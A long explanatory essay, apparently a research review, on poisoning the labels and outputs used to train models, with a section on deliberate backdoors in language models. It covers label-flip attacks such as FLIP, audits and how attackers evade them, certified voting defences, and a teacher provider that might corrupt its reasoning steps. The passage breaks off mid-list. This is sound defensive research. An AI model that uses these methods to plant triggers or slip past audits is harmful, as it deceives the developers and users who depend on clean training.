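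In these cases the teacher's owner made the complaint, and nobody has accused it of poisoning the students. But the developers allegedly trained on labels from a company that does not want them to succeed. The allegations also suggest that such developers may often rely on an unknown intermediary. Anthropic says that the companies reached Claude through commercial resellers, one of which ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once. A reseller passes on every prompt and reply, so it could alter the replies or secretly substitute another model.

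DeepSeek also allegedly used Claude as a reward model, asking it to grade answers against a list of criteria. The experiments in *Radioactive Feedback* suggest that an unwilling teacher could influence its students through grades alone.

### Would a teacher's owner spoil its own outputs?

A company that detects unauthorised distillation can close the accounts involved, but new ones may replace them. It could instead keep replying but make the replies less useful for training. For example, the teacher model might give the correct final answer to a mathematics problem but alter the steps. A customer who wanted only the answer would lose little, but a student model trained to reproduce the steps could learn to reason badly. This would be poisoning by the definition used here, even if the company considered it self-defence.

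Anthropic has said it is developing safeguards "designed to reduce the efficacy of model outputs for illicit distillation" without making the service worse for legitimate customers. It does not explain how they would work. They could hide or shorten the model's reasoning, which would withhold information without corrupting it. The announcement is good evidence that a major provider has considered making its outputs harder to learn from, but not that any provider has deliberately served harmful outputs.

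Spoiling outputs could also harm customers who are not distilling. The 16 million exchanges averaged roughly 670 per account, which is not obviously suspicious for a business customer. Anthropic says that one reseller mixed distillation requests with unrelated customers' requests to make detection harder. If a provider altered every reply to a suspicious account, some of those customers would get worse answers too. A developer who distils with the provider's permission and buys access directly has much less reason to worry.

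### Why silence is weak evidence

Google could detect the false reports to Gmail because they arrived in large numbers and pushed the filter in an obvious direction. A backdoor built from a few hundred false labels would leave few such signs, and each label could pass for an honest mistake. The attacker would want to keep it secret, and a developer who found it might not want to tell customers.

A simple calculation shows how little the lack of public cases reveals. Suppose that 20 attacks have succeeded, and that each independently has a 5% chance of becoming public. The chance that none of them has become public is

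0.95²⁰ = 0.36

Even after 20 successful attacks, there would be about a one-in-three chance that none had become public. If each attack had a 50% chance of becoming public, that chance would be only about one in a million. Nobody knows how often label-poisoning attacks become public, but backdoors are hard to detect, which suggests that the rate is low.

We would also expect no reports of backdoors if nobody had tried to plant one. Most of the people in these cases wanted something more immediate: spam that reaches inboxes, pay for little work, or stolen data to use for extortion. A backdoor is useful only if the poisoned labels survive until training, the developer deploys the resulting model, and the attacker can give it an input with the trigger. Criminals who can make money by stealing a dataset may see little reason to bother. A government or a competitor might be more patient, and would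 have even more reason to keep a success quiet.

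## Can an audit find false labels before training?

A label audit scores each training example by how suspicious its label looks. A developer can run one before training the final model and delete the examples with the highest scores. The survey *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (2025) predicts that such checks will expose attacks that rely on wrong labels, because the label plainly doesn't fit the image. Most of those attacks also put the trigger in the mislabelled images, so an audit has more to detect than it does with FLIP, which changes only labels.

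To audit labels, a developer chooses features, a scoring formula, and a rule for how many examples to delete. The features are a list of numbers that represents each image. They can come from a model trained on the suspect labels or from a frozen encoder, a pretrained network that the developer leaves unchanged and that never receives the labels. The formula turns the features and labels into a score.

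### Two simple scores

Suppose there are five images, three of trucks and two of deer, and a single number represents each one. An attacker has labelled one of the truck images "deer".

| Image | Feature | Label | Nearest two images with a different label | How much closer to the other class average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truck | 1 | Truck | 1 of 2 | 0 |
| Truck | 2 | Truck | 1 of 2 | 0 |
| Truck | 3 | Deer | 2 of 2 | 1.5 |
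| Deer | 7 | Deer | 0 of 2 | 0 |
| Deer | 8 | Deer | 0 of 2 | 0 |

Neighbour disagreement is the share of an image's nearest neighbours that have a different label. The mislabelled truck's two nearest neighbours are labelled as trucks, so its score is 100%.

The other score uses class averages. The images labelled "truck" average 1.5 and those labelled "deer" average 6. The mislabelled truck is 3 away from the deer average but only 1.5 from the truck average, so it scores 1.5. Every other image is closest to the average of its own class and scores zero.

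The false label also distorts both scores. It makes two correctly labelled trucks look half suspicious, and it pulls the deer average down from 7.5 to 6. One remedy is to drop the images furthest from each class average and recalculate the averages. Dropping the mislabelled truck from the deer average doubles the truck's score to 3. Dey and Islam compared many audits of FLIP's labels in October 2026. Their class-average audit below drops the furthest 20% of each class in this way, and their neighbour check uses 20 neighbours.

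### Confident Learning

Developers already use audits to find accidental labeling errors. *Confident Learning* (Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang, 2019) describes a widely used method based on a classifier's predicted probabilities. The developer splits the dataset into parts, trains a model on all but one, and uses it to predict the labels in the part left out. Repeating this for every part gives each image a prediction from a model that did not train on that image's label.

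The developer then sets a threshold for each class:

t(c) = average probability of class c, over the images labelled c

An image is suspect if the model's probability for a class other than its label reaches that class's threshold. If two or more classes reach their thresholds, the most probable one counts. Suppose the threshold is 0.9 for trucks and 0.6 for cats. An image labelled "deer" is suspect if the model gives it a 0.92 probability of being a truck, but not if the probability is 0.7. An image labelled "dog" is suspect if the model gives it a 0.65 probability of being a cat. Separate thresholds are useful because a model can be much more confident about some classes than others.

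Northcutt and colleagues assume that the chance of an error depends only on the true class. This is reasonable for honest mistakes, since people confuse leopards with jaguars far more often than with bathtubs. But a FLIP attacker picks particular trucks to mislabel, so the chance of an error also varies within a class. *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty* (2021) found that even for honest mistakes, the errors their method flagged on CIFAR-10 did not closely match the ones people recognised.

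### Looking for traces in a trained model

Audits designed for backdoors have usually taken their features from a model trained on the suspect data. Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, reasoned that a network learns to amplify a trigger because the trigger predicts the label so well. Inside the network, the poisoned examples should then stand apart from the others with the same label. For each class, the developer finds the direction v in which the features vary most, and calculates

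score = ((r − average r) · v)²

where r is one image's features. The developer deletes the highest-scoring examples and trains a new model. The number to delete is 1.5 times an upper limit on the number of poisoned examples, which the developer has to guess.

Tran and colleagues prove that the method separates the two groups when

(distance between their averages)² ≥ 6σ² / ε

Here ε is the poisoned share of the class, and σ² is an upper bound on the variance of either group in any direction. The proof requires a gap of about 11σ if 5% of the class is poisoned, and about 24σ if only 1% is. The method can still succeed with a smaller gap, but small attacks are harder to find.

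Ordinary variation between images can also hide the poison. Suppose clean deer pictures have a standard deviation of 10 units in one direction and 1 unit in another, and the poison shifts its images by 5 units in the second direction. Checking only the direction of greatest variation would miss the poison. *SPECTRE* (Hayase, Kong and colleagues, 2021) rescales the features so that clean images vary equally in every direction. In this example, the poisoned images would then be five standard deviations from the clean average.

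The rescaling has to use estimates that a minority of bad examples cannot distort much. *Towards a Defense Against Federated Backdoor Attacks Under Continuous Training* (2022) shows that rescaling with ordinary estimates scales away the variation the poison adds along with all other variation. SPECTRE then uses a score from *Quantum Entropy Scoring for Fast Robust Mean Estimation and Improved Outlier Detection* (2019) that is high for examples that cause unusual variation in any direction, not just one.

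### FLIP against three defences

Jha and colleagues tested their attack against spectral signatures, SPECTRE and a clustering method that splits each class into two groups to find a suspicious one. The table shows the attack's success with 1,500 flipped labels, after cleaning and retraining.

| Trigger | No defence | Clustering | Spectral signatures | SPECTRE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sinusoidal | 99.8% | 86.3% | 79.4% | 1.7% |
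| Patch in each corner | 99.9% | 96.4% | 98.3% | 3.4% |
| Three pixels | 29.9% | 30.4% | 2.5% | 0.1% |

Clustering and spectral signatures mostly failed, although spectral signatures stopped the weak three-pixel attack. SPECTRE stopped all three attacks. With the sinusoidal trigger, it also raised clean accuracy from 89.87% to 91.47% because it removed so many false labels. Hayase and Oh helped to design both FLIP and SPECTRE, but Dey and Islam later confirmed the result independently, with 0.97% attack success and 90.94% clean accuracy on the same released labels.

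Jha and colleagues recommend SPECTRE for distillation too, but these tests used only hard labels. SoftFLIP can alter every label in the dataset slightly, which would leave no small group of bad examples to delete. SPECTRE's success may also depend on the attack and the dataset. *Backdoor Attacks Against Dataset Distillation* (2023) tested it on a different kind of attack, in which the developer trains on a few synthetic images that stand in for a large dataset. SPECTRE separated the poisoned images from the clean ones in a dataset of house-number images but not in CIFAR-10.

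### The features matter most

False labels are hard to find using the features of a model trained on them, because training moves the features of a truck mislabelled as a deer towards those of real deer. Dey and Islam measured how much this matters by computing the same scores on different features.

They report results as AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen falsely labelled image has a higher score than a randomly chosen correctly labelled one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

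For the attack that makes dogs pass as cats, the neighbour check had an AUROC of 0.546, barely better than guessing, when it used features from a model trained on the poisoned labels. The AUROC was 0.967 with features from DINOv2, a publicly available encoder trained on images without labels, and 0.995 with features from a model that had the same architecture as the first but was trained on the correct labels. The last result shows that the first model's features were poor because the model had fitted the false labels, not because classifiers' features are poor in general. This last test isn't a usable defence, since a developer who has the correct labels doesn't need an audit.

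The frozen encoder helps only if the score compares an image with its assigned label. Clustering within the cat class had an AUROC of 0.903 on the poisoned model's features but 0.122 on the encoder's. Clustering splits a class into groups without comparing its images with other classes, so it depends on the poisoned model having already separated the bad examples.

Developers sometimes look for bad labels by checking which examples have a high loss in a trained model. This method also works poorly against FLIP. To find 90% of the false labels on trucks, a loss filter would delete 14,382 correctly labelled images, compared with 69 for the class-average audit on the encoder's features. On dogs, the loss filter would delete 29,393 and the class-average audit 2,082.

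### What the developer has to delete

An audit is useful only if it improves the model trained afterwards. The table shows averages over three training runs with 1,500 flipped labels and the sinusoidal trigger.

| Attack | Defence | Images deleted | Clean accuracy | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truck → deer | None | 0 | 89.47% | 99.73% |
| Truck → deer | SPECTRE | 10,000 | 90.94% | 0.97% |
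| Truck → deer | Class averages | 2,981 | 92.23% | 0.20% |
| Dog → cat | None | 0 | 89.33% | 94.67% |
| Dog → cat | SPECTRE | 10,000 | 89.12% | 51.30% |
| Dog → cat | Class averages | 2,728 | 91.88% | 24.30% |

On trucks and deer, the class-average audit removed the backdoor and brought accuracy back to nearly the 92.57% that a model trained on correct labels reaches. SPECTRE stopped the attack almost as well but deleted a fifth of the dataset, because about a fifth of the images labelled "deer" had false labels and a developer who doesn't know which class the attacker chose has to cut that much from all ten classes.

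SPECTRE's scores are comparable only within a class. Nearly all the false labels were in the cat class, but when Dey and Islam first deleted the 2,728 highest-scoring examples across the whole dataset, 2,372 of them came from other classes, and the audit caught only 23.3% of the false labels. Deleting the 2,728 highest-scoring examples in the cat class instead would have caught 80.5%, making SPECTRE roughly competitive with the class-average audit on this pair, but a developer doesn't know which class was targeted.

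The class-average audit also has no tested deletion rule of its own. The neighbour check deletes an image when more than half of its neighbours disagree with its label, which gave the totals of 2,981 and 2,728 deleted images. Dey and Islam deleted the same numbers of images with the class-average audit. A developer could run both checks and do the same, but the results don't show how well the class-average audit works with a threshold chosen for its own scores.

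### Harder pairs of classes

Dey and Islam also tried to make cars pass as trucks and cats pass as dogs. After the class-average audit, these attacks succeeded 24.6% and 24.4% of the time, almost the same as the 24.3% for the attack on dogs. Ordinary confusion between classes explains around six percentage points of that 24.3%.

Before running any attacks, Dey and Islam tried to predict where the audit would work. For every pair of classes, they counted how many images of one class could be given the other class's label without most of their neighbours having a different label. No truck could be relabelled as a deer this way, but 72 cars could be relabelled as trucks, 82 cats as dogs and 265 dogs as cats. An attacker has more images to choose from where the encoder's features for two classes overlap.

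The count doesn't predict how much of the attack survives, since pairs with counts of 72 and 265 gave practically the same result. A count of zero may mean that the audit will remove the backdoor, but only one of the 29 CIFAR-10 pairs with that count has had the full test. Computing the count also requires the correct labels, so a developer can't use it to screen a suspect dataset. Three of the four tested pairs were among the hardest in the dataset by this measure, so the audit might do better on a typical pair.

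### Why a better detection score can give a worse model

AUROC depends on the whole ranking, but a developer deletes only the top of it, so an audit with a higher AUROC can remove fewer false labels. Suppose 100 of 10,000 images have false labels and the developer deletes the 200 images that the audit ranks as most suspect. One audit ranks 50 of the falsely labelled images first and the other 50 behind 1,000 correctly labelled ones. Its AUROC is 0.95, and the developer removes 50 false labels. Another audit ranks all 100 falsely labelled images just behind 300 correctly labelled ones. Its AUROC is 0.97, but the developer removes no false labels.

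A developer who used AUROC to choose between Confident Learning and the class-average audit would also have picked the wrong one on two of the four pairs. On dogs and cats, using the same encoder, Confident Learning had an AUROC of 0.959, compared with 0.951 for the class-average audit. But when each audit deleted 2,728 images, the attack still succeeded 67.3% of the time after Confident Learning and 25.7% after the class-average audit. On trucks and deer, the attack succeeded 51.3% of the time after Confident Learning and 0.2% after the class-average audit.

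Choosing by the area under the precision-recall curve, which gives more weight to the top of the ranking, would have led to the right audit on all four. Dey and Islam argue that this measure can mislead too. On dogs and cats, dropping outliers from the class averages raised it from 0.673 to 0.727, but attack success afterwards was slightly higher, at 25.7% instead of 23.0%. That difference is no larger than the variation between training runs, so the evidence against this measure is much weaker than the evidence against AUROC.

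No detection score accounts for how much each false label contributes to the backdoor, so an audit could find most of the flipped labels and miss the ones that contribute most. A developer also can't calculate either measure on a suspect dataset, because both require knowing which labels are false.

### When the attacker knows the audit

The results so far are for an attacker who ignores the audit. Dey and Islam also gave an attacker the developer's encoder and scoring code. This attacker discards any flip whose score would exceed a chosen limit, then uses the best remaining flips according to FLIP.

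When the attacker chose flips to evade the class-average audit on dogs and cats, that audit found only 1.4% of them. The neighbour check, which had done worse in the earlier tests, found 58.5% of the same flips. It is harder to evade partly because its score can take only 21 values with 20 neighbours, so an attacker cannot lower it gradually. At one limit, the attacker could find 579 flips that would evade the class-average audit but only 5 that would evade the neighbour check.

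Switching to the neighbour check made little difference to the final model in a further test, where each audit deleted 5% of the data. Against the attacker who had prepared for class averages, the neighbour check caught 45.0% of the flips and the class-average audit caught 28.4%. The attack success rates were 22.2% and 24.2% respectively. Three training runs are too few to tell these results apart. Against an attacker who had prepared for the neighbour check, switching to class averages was slightly worse than keeping the neighbour check.

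Dey and Islam conclude that beyond some point, catching more false labels stops reducing attack success. Part of the reason may be that the attacker flips more labels than the attack needs. FLIP's original attack on trucks works almost as well with 1,000 flips as with 1,500, so an audit could remove a third of the flips and barely weaken it. But this cannot fully explain the result on dogs, where attack success was far below its maximum. Dey and Islam's conclusion rests on one pair of classes and a difference of two percentage points, and I would want to see it hold on other datasets before relying on it.

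Evading the audit also made the attack much weaker. Deletion reduced attack success by only four or five points in these tests, so the evading attacks must have succeeded less than a third of the time even without a defence, compared with 94.7% for the ordinary attack. On trucks and deer, attack success fell to 0.2% when the attacker used only flips that most neighbours would not contradict. An audit can therefore help even if it finds few false labels, because evading it limits the attacker to less effective flips.

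A more capable attacker might avoid this loss. The attacker in these experiments chose which flips to keep from a finished FLIP attack. It did not rerun FLIP's search to account for the audit, and it could not change the false label each image received.

### Cost and limits

An audit with a frozen encoder adds little time to training. Running DINOv2 on all 50,000 images took about 8% as long as training the model, and calculating the class-average scores took less than a tenth of a second. The audit and the final training run together took as long as 1.08 training runs. SPECTRE took 2.00, because the developer has to train a model on the poisoned labels before the audit can begin. These timings come from one shared cluster and are more useful as ratios than as exact figures.

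The evidence is narrow because Dey and Islam used only one dataset, one architecture, one number of flips and one working trigger. They did not test GCB, which reportedly needs far fewer false labels than FLIP. Xu and colleagues report that GCB also transfers much better between architectures. In their tests on a vision transformer, GCB succeeded every time, while FLIP labels designed on a ResNet succeeded 3.4% of the time. An audit that stops FLIP may not stop GCB, which a developer is more likely to face.

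The encoder is an even more important limitation. DINOv2's training images included many photographs like CIFAR-10's. Classifying each test image by its nearest neighbours in DINOv2's features is 96.3% accurate, so the encoder already separates the ten classes better than the model the developer is trying to train. Developers often pay for labels because no existing model does the task that well. For medical scans, satellite images or factory inspection, similar images might not be close together in the encoder's features, and the audit could fail. Nobody has yet tested this against FLIP's labels. The developer also has to trust whoever trained the encoder.

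Dey and Islam tried only one remedy, which was to delete the suspicious images. A developer could instead send them to new annotators. Relabelling 2,981 of 50,000 images would add about 6% to the number of labels and would keep the correctly labelled images that the audit flagged by mistake. This would work only if the new annotators were honest, and it wouldn't correct the false labels that the audit missed.

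### Preference labels

These scores do not transfer directly to preference labels. A developer can compare a truck labelled "deer" with other trucks, but "the first answer is better" is not a class in the same sense, because the order of the answers is arbitrary. The developer would have to compare pairs by how their two answers differ, and similar differences can deserve different labels when the prompts differ.

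In *RLTHF* (2025), a model used to check labels disagreed with 25% of those in Anthropic's preference data and 20% of those in a dataset of summaries. The researchers flipped all of these labels and trained models with DPO on both versions of each dataset. The models trained on the flipped labels improved more, which suggests that the check corrected more mistakes than it introduced.

That is encouraging for general data quality but less so for finding an attack. If an attacker poisoned a further 5% of the preferences and the check flagged every one, only about one flagged pair in six would be poisoned. Deleting all the flagged pairs would remove 30% of the data. An attacker can also avoid detection by flipping only pairs with similar scores, as RankPoison does.

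*When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) presents a method that estimates the probability that each label is wrong while the model trains. In its experiments, the estimates clearly separated flipped labels from the rest, and the method coped better with flips than several alternatives did. The method changes the training rather than cleaning the data beforehand, but a developer could use its estimates as an audit. However, the researchers generated the flips from a probability model rather than having an attacker choose them to escape detection.

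This difference between noise and attack also appears in the wider literature. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* lists several earlier methods that protect training on a fixed preference dataset against random noise. The earlier defence it cites against deliberate attacks was designed for online training, where annotators judge new answers as the model learns.

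*SAFER* (2025) examines preference data through a reward model's internal activations. It uses a sparse autoencoder, a network that separates the activations into many features, some of which people can interpret. Researchers can then look for preference pairs that strongly affect safety-related features. Unlike a single score, this could help a person understand why a pair looks suspicious. But if the reward model was trained on the suspect preferences, its features may have the same problem as those of a classifier trained on false labels. A reward model trained on separate, trusted data would be safer, if the developer has any.

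### Written replies

A written reply is not chosen from a fixed set, and two good replies to the same prompt can share few words. Disagreement between neighbours is therefore weak evidence that either is false. An audit has to look instead for something unusual in the reply itself or in how a model represents it.

*Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025) applies the spectral method to training data for code models. Such data needs a defense, since every attack configuration the paper tested could reach 100% success, even with 1% of the data poisoned. But the method again takes its features from a model trained on the suspect data, and it was one of the two methods that mostly failed against FLIP. It is also better suited to finding code with an odd trigger than a reply that is only slightly biased.

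Phantom Transfer is even harder to detect, because the filters that Draganov and colleagues tried found almost nothing suspicious in individual replies. If one biased teacher wrote every reply in the dataset, the developer also has no unbiased replies to compare them with. Deleting the most suspicious tenth would still leave a dataset written entirely by that teacher.

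## Can training be made provably safe against a limited number of false labels?

An audit can miss false labels, and it guarantees nothing about the model trained afterwards. Another approach leaves any false labels in place and trains the model so that a limited number of them cannot change its prediction. Each prediction comes with a certificate, a number r such that changing r or fewer training labels would not change the predicted class for that input. This guarantee holds even if the attacker knows the whole training method and chooses the most damaging labels.

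A developer can compute a certificate without having the correct labels. Suppose the developer trains on suspect labels and computes a certificate of r = 200 for a photograph. If an attacker changed at most 200 labels, training on the labels from before the attack would have given the same class. Honest mistakes do not count towards the 200, because they were already in those labels. But the developer has to assume a limit on the number of labels the attacker changed, and the predicted class can still be wrong.

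Researchers therefore report certified accuracy at r, the share of test inputs that the model classifies correctly with a certificate of at least r.

### Splitting the labels and voting

Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, proposed a method called SS-DPA, which works as follows:

1. Train a network on all the images without any labels, so that it turns each image into a list of features.
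2. Sort the images by their pixel values and deal them out in turn, like cards, into k parts.
3. Train one classifier on the labels in each part, using the shared features.
4. Let the k classifiers vote on each new input.

The first two steps ignore the labels, so the attacker cannot influence the features or move an image to another part. One false label therefore affects one part, and so at most one vote. At worst, that classifier switches from the winning class to the runner-up, which reduces the lead by two. This gives

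r = (votes for the winner − votes for the runner-up − t) / 2, rounded down

where t is 1 if the runner-up would win a tie and 0 otherwise. The proof also requires that a classifier come out the same whenever its part is unchanged, so Levine and Feizi fix the random seeds used in training.

Suppose there are 1,000 parts, and 700 classifiers vote "truck", 200 vote "deer" and the rest choose other classes. After 249 false labels, the vote is at worst 451 to 449. After 250, it can be tied at 450 each. The prediction therefore tolerates 250 false labels if "truck" wins ties and 249 if "deer" does. SS-DPA gives ties to the class with the lower number in the dataset. In CIFAR-10, "deer" comes before "truck", so r is 249.

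Even a unanimous vote of 1,000 classifiers tolerates at most 500 false labels. A developer who wants a guarantee against more false labels has to split the training data into more parts, which leaves each classifier with fewer labels to learn from.

| Dataset | Parts | Labels per part | Accuracy of one classifier | Accuracy of the vote | False labels tolerated on half of all test images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
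| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 1,000 | 89.1% | 90.9% | 25 |
| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 200 | 86.3% | 90.3% | 124 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | 50 | 75.8% | 89.0% | 392 |
| MNIST | 1,200 | 50 | 80.8% | 95.6% | 485 |
| MNIST | 3,000 | 20 | 57.7% | 93.9% | 645 |
| Traffic signs | 400 | About 98 | 83.6% | 95.8% | 176 |

The loss of accuracy is modest. With 1,000 parts, the vote is 89.0% accurate on CIFAR-10, compared with about 92.5% for a ResNet-32 trained normally on correct labels, although the two use different networks. Each classifier takes about 20 seconds to train, so training all 1,000 takes about five and a half hours on one graphics processor, plus the time to learn the features. The developer can train many of the classifiers at once.

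These results depend heavily on the images being trustworthy. Levine and Feizi also built a version that defends against attackers who can add or remove whole training examples. Its classifiers cannot share features learned from all the images, because the attacker may have tampered with some of them. On CIFAR-10 with 50 parts, accuracy fell to 70.2%, and for half of the test images the guarantee held against only nine insertions or deletions.

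In an extreme case of relying on clean images, Levine and Feizi distinguished the digits 1 and 7 by grouping the images into two clusters without labels, then using the labels only to decide which cluster was which. The classifier was 95.5% accurate, and every correct prediction was certified to stay the same with up to 5,952 of the 13,007 labels false. This works only when the classes separate without labels. Otherwise, the certificates would still be valid, but the predictions might be too inaccurate to be useful.

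### Adding noise to the labels

Rosenfeld, Winston and colleagues (2020), in *Certified Robustness to Label-Flipping Attacks via Randomized Smoothing*, had earlier used random noise instead of separate parts. Imagine training many classifiers, each time after flipping every label at random with probability q, and letting them vote. If one class wins easily despite all this noise, a few deliberate flips should not matter either. With two classes, the prediction tolerates any number of false labels up to

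r = ln(4p(1 − p)) / (2(1 − 2q) · ln(q / (1 − q)))

where p is the winning class's share of the vote. If p is 99%, the prediction tolerates 19 false labels when q is 40%, but none when q is 10%. More noise gives a larger certificate for the same vote, but it also makes a clear majority harder to achieve. A more expensive calculation certifies about twice as many flips for a given vote.

Rosenfeld and colleagues avoid training all these classifiers by using a linear classifier, for which they can calculate a bound on p directly. The classifier works on features learned without the suspect labels, as in SS-DPA.

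On CIFAR-10, half of the test images tolerated 175 false labels, less than half the number SS-DPA later achieved. In a smaller test with 1,800 training images of dogs and fish, a simple attack could change more than 99% of an undefended model's predictions with at most 23 false labels per prediction. The smoothed classifier labeled 81.3% of test images correctly with a guarantee that 23 false labels could not change the prediction.

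### Are the certificates large enough?

SS-DPA with 1,000 parts cannot certify a prediction against more than 500 false labels, and FLIP usually uses 1,000. Certifying against 1,000 would take at least 2,000 parts, each with 25 labels and therefore only two or three per class. But SS-DPA can certify against some attacks that use fewer false labels. Its predictions on half of the ordinary test images are certified against 392 false labels, more than the 300 that were enough for FLIP with the corner patches or the 45 or so that GCB reportedly needs.

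An attack that uses more false labels than the certificate covers may still fail. The proof assumes that every false label corrupts a different classifier and that the attacker can choose a new set of labels for each test image, but a backdoor attacker has to use the same set for all triggered images. FLIP's labels are also designed for a single network trained on the whole dataset, so they may work less well on 1,000 small classifiers.

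### Exact certificates

SS-DPA assumes that one false label is enough to change a classifier's vote, which is very pessimistic for a classifier trained on thousands of labels. An exact certificate gives the largest number of false labels that cannot change the prediction. *Exact Certification of (Graph) Neural Networks Against Label Poisoning* (2024) derived such certificates for very wide networks, but the calculation was practical only for a few hundred labelled examples.

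Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues (2026), in *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning*, made the calculation fast enough for CIFAR-10. In theory, an infinitely wide network trained in a particular way makes the same predictions as a simpler method that compares a new input with each training image. If the training is also strongly regularised, which limits the influence of any single example, the prediction is just the sign of a sum:

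score = Σ yᵢ · Qᵢ

Here yᵢ is the label of training image i, written as +1 or −1, and Qᵢ measures that image's similarity to the new input. Suppose five training images contribute 4, 3, 3, 2 and −2, for a score of 10. Flipping a label reverses its contribution, so the most damaging attack starts with the largest positive contribution. Flipping the first label lowers the score to 2, and flipping the second lowers it to −4. The prediction therefore tolerates exactly one false label. The version for ten classes works similarly.

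When Mohgaonkar and colleagues applied this to a single model trained on all of CIFAR-10, they could certify what they call a non-trivial share of the test images at 1,000 false labels. The single model had a much higher certified accuracy than an ensemble of the same models trained on separate parts of the data. Splitting the data may therefore lose some of the robustness a model already has.

They also combined exact certificates with voting. With one kind of classifier, splitting the training data into 10 parts gave a median tolerance of 219 false labels on CIFAR-10, compared with 173 for 1,000 parts. Using 10 parts takes less training, but 219 is still below the 392 that Levine and Feizi reported with different classifiers. The newer method's median also counts only correctly classified images, which favours it in this comparison.

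The certificates are exact only for infinitely wide networks. For real networks, they are approximations that improve with width. The CIFAR-10 model was also very simple, a linear network with one hidden layer on top of features learned without labels. A developer who trains a whole ResNet on the suspect labels gets no such certificate. Other methods can certify networks of ordinary width, but Mohgaonkar and colleagues report that the resulting bounds can become useless after a few training steps.

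### Triggers and hostile teachers

These certificates cover backdoors, even though they aren't defined in terms of triggers, because they hold for each input separately, including inputs that contain a trigger. If 700 classifiers classify a photograph of a truck with a trigger as a truck and 200 classify it as a deer, an attacker who changed at most 249 training labels cannot have altered that prediction.

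However, the certificate guarantees only that the prediction is the one the original labels would have produced. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) therefore assumes that the trigger does not already fool an unpoisoned model. The certified accuracies above also come from ordinary test images. A trigger could make the vote closer, so fewer triggered images might have large certificates.

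A certificate is no help against a hostile teacher that supplies every label, because all the labels could be false (50,000 of them for CIFAR-10). To be certified against that many false labels, a model would have to give the same answers whatever its labels were, so it would learn nothing from them. A classifier that always predicts the same class meets this requirement, but its accuracy on CIFAR-10 is only 10%.

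Voting could still help a developer who has many independent suppliers, because the proof limits the number of parts an attacker can corrupt, however many labels are false within each part. Suppose 250 annotators each label 200 random images, and the developer trains one classifier on each annotator's labels. An attacker with 25 of the accounts could falsify 5,000 labels but change only 25 votes, so any prediction with a lead of more than 50 votes would be safe. In the CIFAR-10 experiment with 250 parts, at least half of the test images had a lead of nearly 250. This use of voting follows from the proof, but Levine and Feizi did not test it. Their experiment used the dataset's own labels, and real annotators would make more mistakes. The developer would also have to stop one person from opening many accounts.

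### Language models

Voting can also certify generated text, although the guarantees are much weaker. In *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation*, Ghitu and Wicker (2026) divide the post-training data into parts, train a language model on each, and have the models vote on every token. They assume an attacker who can change whole training examples, so the method also covers false preference labels and false written replies.

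A certificate can guarantee either stability, meaning that the generated text does not change at all, or validity, meaning only that the model does not produce a particular harmful output. Developers often care about validity. Suppose 100 models vote on the next word in advice about what to mix with bleach, and 60 choose "water", 30 "vinegar" and 10 "ammonia". If "water" wins ties, an attacker must change 16 votes to replace it with "vinegar" but 26 to replace it with "ammonia", so the validity certificate for "ammonia" is larger than the stability certificate.

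Longer text is harder to certify because each token depends on the ones before it. With preference training, Ghitu and Wicker certified stability for eight tokens, only a few words. They also certified that an AI agent's calls to software tools would remain valid when an attacker had changed up to 0.5% of the dataset. Certificates were much stronger for supervised fine-tuning than for DPO. In tests with actual backdoor attacks, voting reduced their success rate from 40–48% to below 6%.

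The main practical obstacle is that the developer has to run every model in the ensemble to produce each token, which slows generation. Ghitu and Wicker call this delay an open challenge. Training only part of each model shortens the delay but weakens the guarantees. The certificates also cover only the data that the developer divided among the models. If the pretrained model already contained a backdoor, every copy would start with it.

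For preference labels alone, there is a cheaper but weaker kind of guarantee. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* studies DPO on a simplified model that scores answers from fixed features. In that model, flipping a label always shifts the training gradient by the same amount, β times the difference between the two answers' features. The developer can therefore calculate before training how much harm each flip could do, without knowing which labels are false. If the attacker can flip at most K preferences out of N, the developer removes the K pairs that could do the most harm. The remaining false labels can then shift the gradient by at most

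K · δ / (N − K)

where δ is the largest shift that any remaining pair could cause. Removing honest pairs also changes the result, and the paper bounds that effect separately. Together, the bounds limit how far the trained model can drift from one trained on all the correct preferences. They do not guarantee any particular answer, and the paper acknowledges that the limit on drift can be loose. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* also gives two conditions under which no attack with K flips can succeed, but for the same simplified kind of model.

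## What can be checked about a teacher and its student?

Certificates don't help when one teacher supplies every label, so a developer who distils has to examine the teacher before training, limit what the student can learn from it during training, and test the student afterwards.

A developer can most easily check who trained the teacher. An established publisher risks its reputation if it releases a poisoned model. If the teacher is a modified copy of a well-known model, the developer can also compare it with the original. A publisher's promise that the model had safety training is less reassuring. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) recounts Anthropic's finding that several kinds of safety training failed to remove backdoors.

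### Why ordinary tests cannot clear a teacher

Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, define a backdoored language model as one that follows two different policies:

P(reply | prompt) = p_target(reply | prompt) if the prompt contains the trigger, and p_baseline(reply | prompt) otherwise

Suppose the baseline policy is the same as an honest model's. The two models then have the same chance, s, of passing any test that never contains the trigger. If the developer thought beforehand that the teacher had a 1% chance of being backdoored, the chance after it passes is

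0.01 · s / (0.01 · s + 0.99 · s) = 0.01

Running more tests does not change the answer. Guessing the trigger is also impractical, because a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows about 33 trillion three-token triggers, and trying a thousand per second would take about 1,000 years.

Real backdoors don't fit this definition exactly. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that part of a trigger is often enough to activate a backdoor. In one very small model, a single token from a five-token trigger did so about half the time. The distillation experiments with common words showed that a backdoor can also slightly change the replies to ordinary prompts. Ordinary tests may therefore detect a careless attacker's backdoor, but a careful attacker can train the model to ignore inputs that nearly match the trigger.

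### Searching for the trigger

Bullwinkel and colleagues, who work at Microsoft, built a scanner that avoids blind guessing. It relies on the tendency of backdoored models to memorise the examples that poisoned them, and works in four steps:

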